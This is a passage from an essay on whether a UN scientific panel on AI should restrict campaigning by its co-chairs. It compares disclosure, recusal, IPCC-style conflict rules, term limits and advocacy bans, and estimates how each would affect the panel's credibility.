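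The Society does not appear to have replied publicly. Its past conduct suggests it leaves its fellows free to campaign. In October 2025, under an earlier president, the Royal Society (2025) said its Council did not think it should police fellows' personal political opinions. A month later it published on its website a *Letter to the Prime Minister* (Royal Society, 2025), in which fellows expressed concern about the school curriculum. So the Society already helps fellows press for policies, at least on education.

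Declaring an AI emergency would be a bigger step, because the Society also advises on the science. The Society would be urging ministers to act quickly, which counts as advocacy on Pielke's broad definition even though the declaration wouldn't name a policy. If the Society later reviewed the evidence on AI risk, critics could say it had announced its conclusion beforehand.

The Society could instead ask fellows in several disciplines how fast AI is advancing in their own fields, and publish the answers within a few months. This would use the mathematicians' evidence and test whether biologists or engineers see the same thing. The drawback is delay, and a survey is unlikely to satisfy people who think there is an emergency.

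### What institutions could do about it

Institutions can deal with overlapping roles in several ways, but with stricter approaches they risk losing more of the people they need. The table applies five of these approaches to the UN panel.

| Remedy | What it would have changed in September 2026 | Whom the panel might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish members' interests | Readers would know about employers, grants and donors | A few experts who value their privacy |
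| Recusal | Members would stay out of passages that affect their employers or funders | Inside knowledge on those passages |
| Separate terms of office | Bengio would campaign before or after his term, not during it | Senior scientists unwilling to stay silent for years |
| IPCC-style conflict rules | Members would declare anything they could gain from; campaigning would remain free | Hardly anyone |
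| Bar the co-chairs from campaigning | Bengio could have described the brief to the Council but not asked for licences | Possibly both co-chairs |

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. The UN already has the information and could add a list of the public calls each member has signed. Opponents would look through the list for material to use against members, but they can find most of it already. Disclosure would answer much of Kahl's complaint and the one in Byline Times, but it would not make a co-chair's demand for licensing sound any more neutral.

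Recusal works well when a panel member's conflict of interest is narrow. A Microsoft employee can leave the room when the panel discusses Microsoft and still explain to colleagues how companies test their systems, which few outsiders know. Kahl reports that the UN assessed candidates' declarations before making nominations and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary, and he regards this as good practice. Recusal works much less well for a campaigner. Someone who publicly demands licences because AI may escape human control has a known position on capabilities, safety and governance, and a co-chair who stood aside from all three could chair little of the panel's work.

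The IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules, the obvious model for the panel, would not stop panel members from campaigning. IPCC governments adopted the rules in 2011, after the InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC for having none. They define a conflict as a situation where someone could gain directly and materially from what the IPCC publishes. A strong opinion from which the holder stands to gain nothing counts as bias, which the IPCC deals with by choosing authors with different perspectives. Under such rules, the technology employees' jobs and LawZero's grant would probably have to be declared, but Bengio's signature on the red lines call would not, and he could still give the same speech.

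Time limits address the problem more directly. The InterAcademy Council also recommended that the IPCC's chair serve for only one assessment. By the documented dates, Bengio's term on the AI Safety Report ended in the month he became co-chair of the UN panel, so the two roles may barely have overlapped. Asking a co-chair to stop campaigning for a term is more demanding. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will double five to nine times in a three-year term. A climate scientist who stays silent that long misses a small part of a long debate, but an AI scientist might miss the part that matters. Rotating the co-chairs every year, to match the panel's annual report, would limit each one's silence to a year.

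A ban on campaigning by leaders would affect only two of the forty members, but they are the two best known. Bengio might well refuse, since he told Transformer that he was putting "all my energy" into the problem. Ressa is a journalist who has spent a decade warning about disinformation, so a broad ban could stop her from doing her job. A workable ban would have to cover only demands for particular AI policies.

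The earlier experiments allow a rough estimate of when a ban would be worthwhile. Ordinary activism cut a climate scientist's perceived competence by about 4%. If a government's acceptance of the evidence fell by the same proportion, and action required both acceptance and pressure, silencing a co-chair would help only if the campaigns lost less than 4% of their pressure without him. The loss might be that small, because Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI companies would still be speaking. With an audience that strongly disliked his politics, his credibility could fall by closer to 26%, the amount by which Republicans marked down a strongly Democratic scientist. Silencing him would then help unless he supplied more than a quarter of the pressure. But his silence wouldn't sway the most hostile governments, such as the United States, because they object to the UN having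 any authority over AI. A ban would mostly help with governments that are still undecided.

Banning assessors from advocacy would also affect who advises policymakers. Bengio was one of four people who opened the Security Council meeting, and the other three, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, lead AI companies. If he had declined to speak, the Council might have heard about the dangers of AI only from people who sell it. Under a ban, he could still have presented the panel's brief and left the subject of licences to someone else. But the diplomats would then have had no independent scientist telling them what to do, while the companies' leaders were free to.

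A lighter rule would let co-chairs campaign but forbid them to use the panel's title when they do. Under that rule, the organisers would have had to list Bengio as scientific director of LawZero, as the UN did in 2025. But Britain reminded people of his other post that year, which suggests that someone present would still have mentioned the omitted title.
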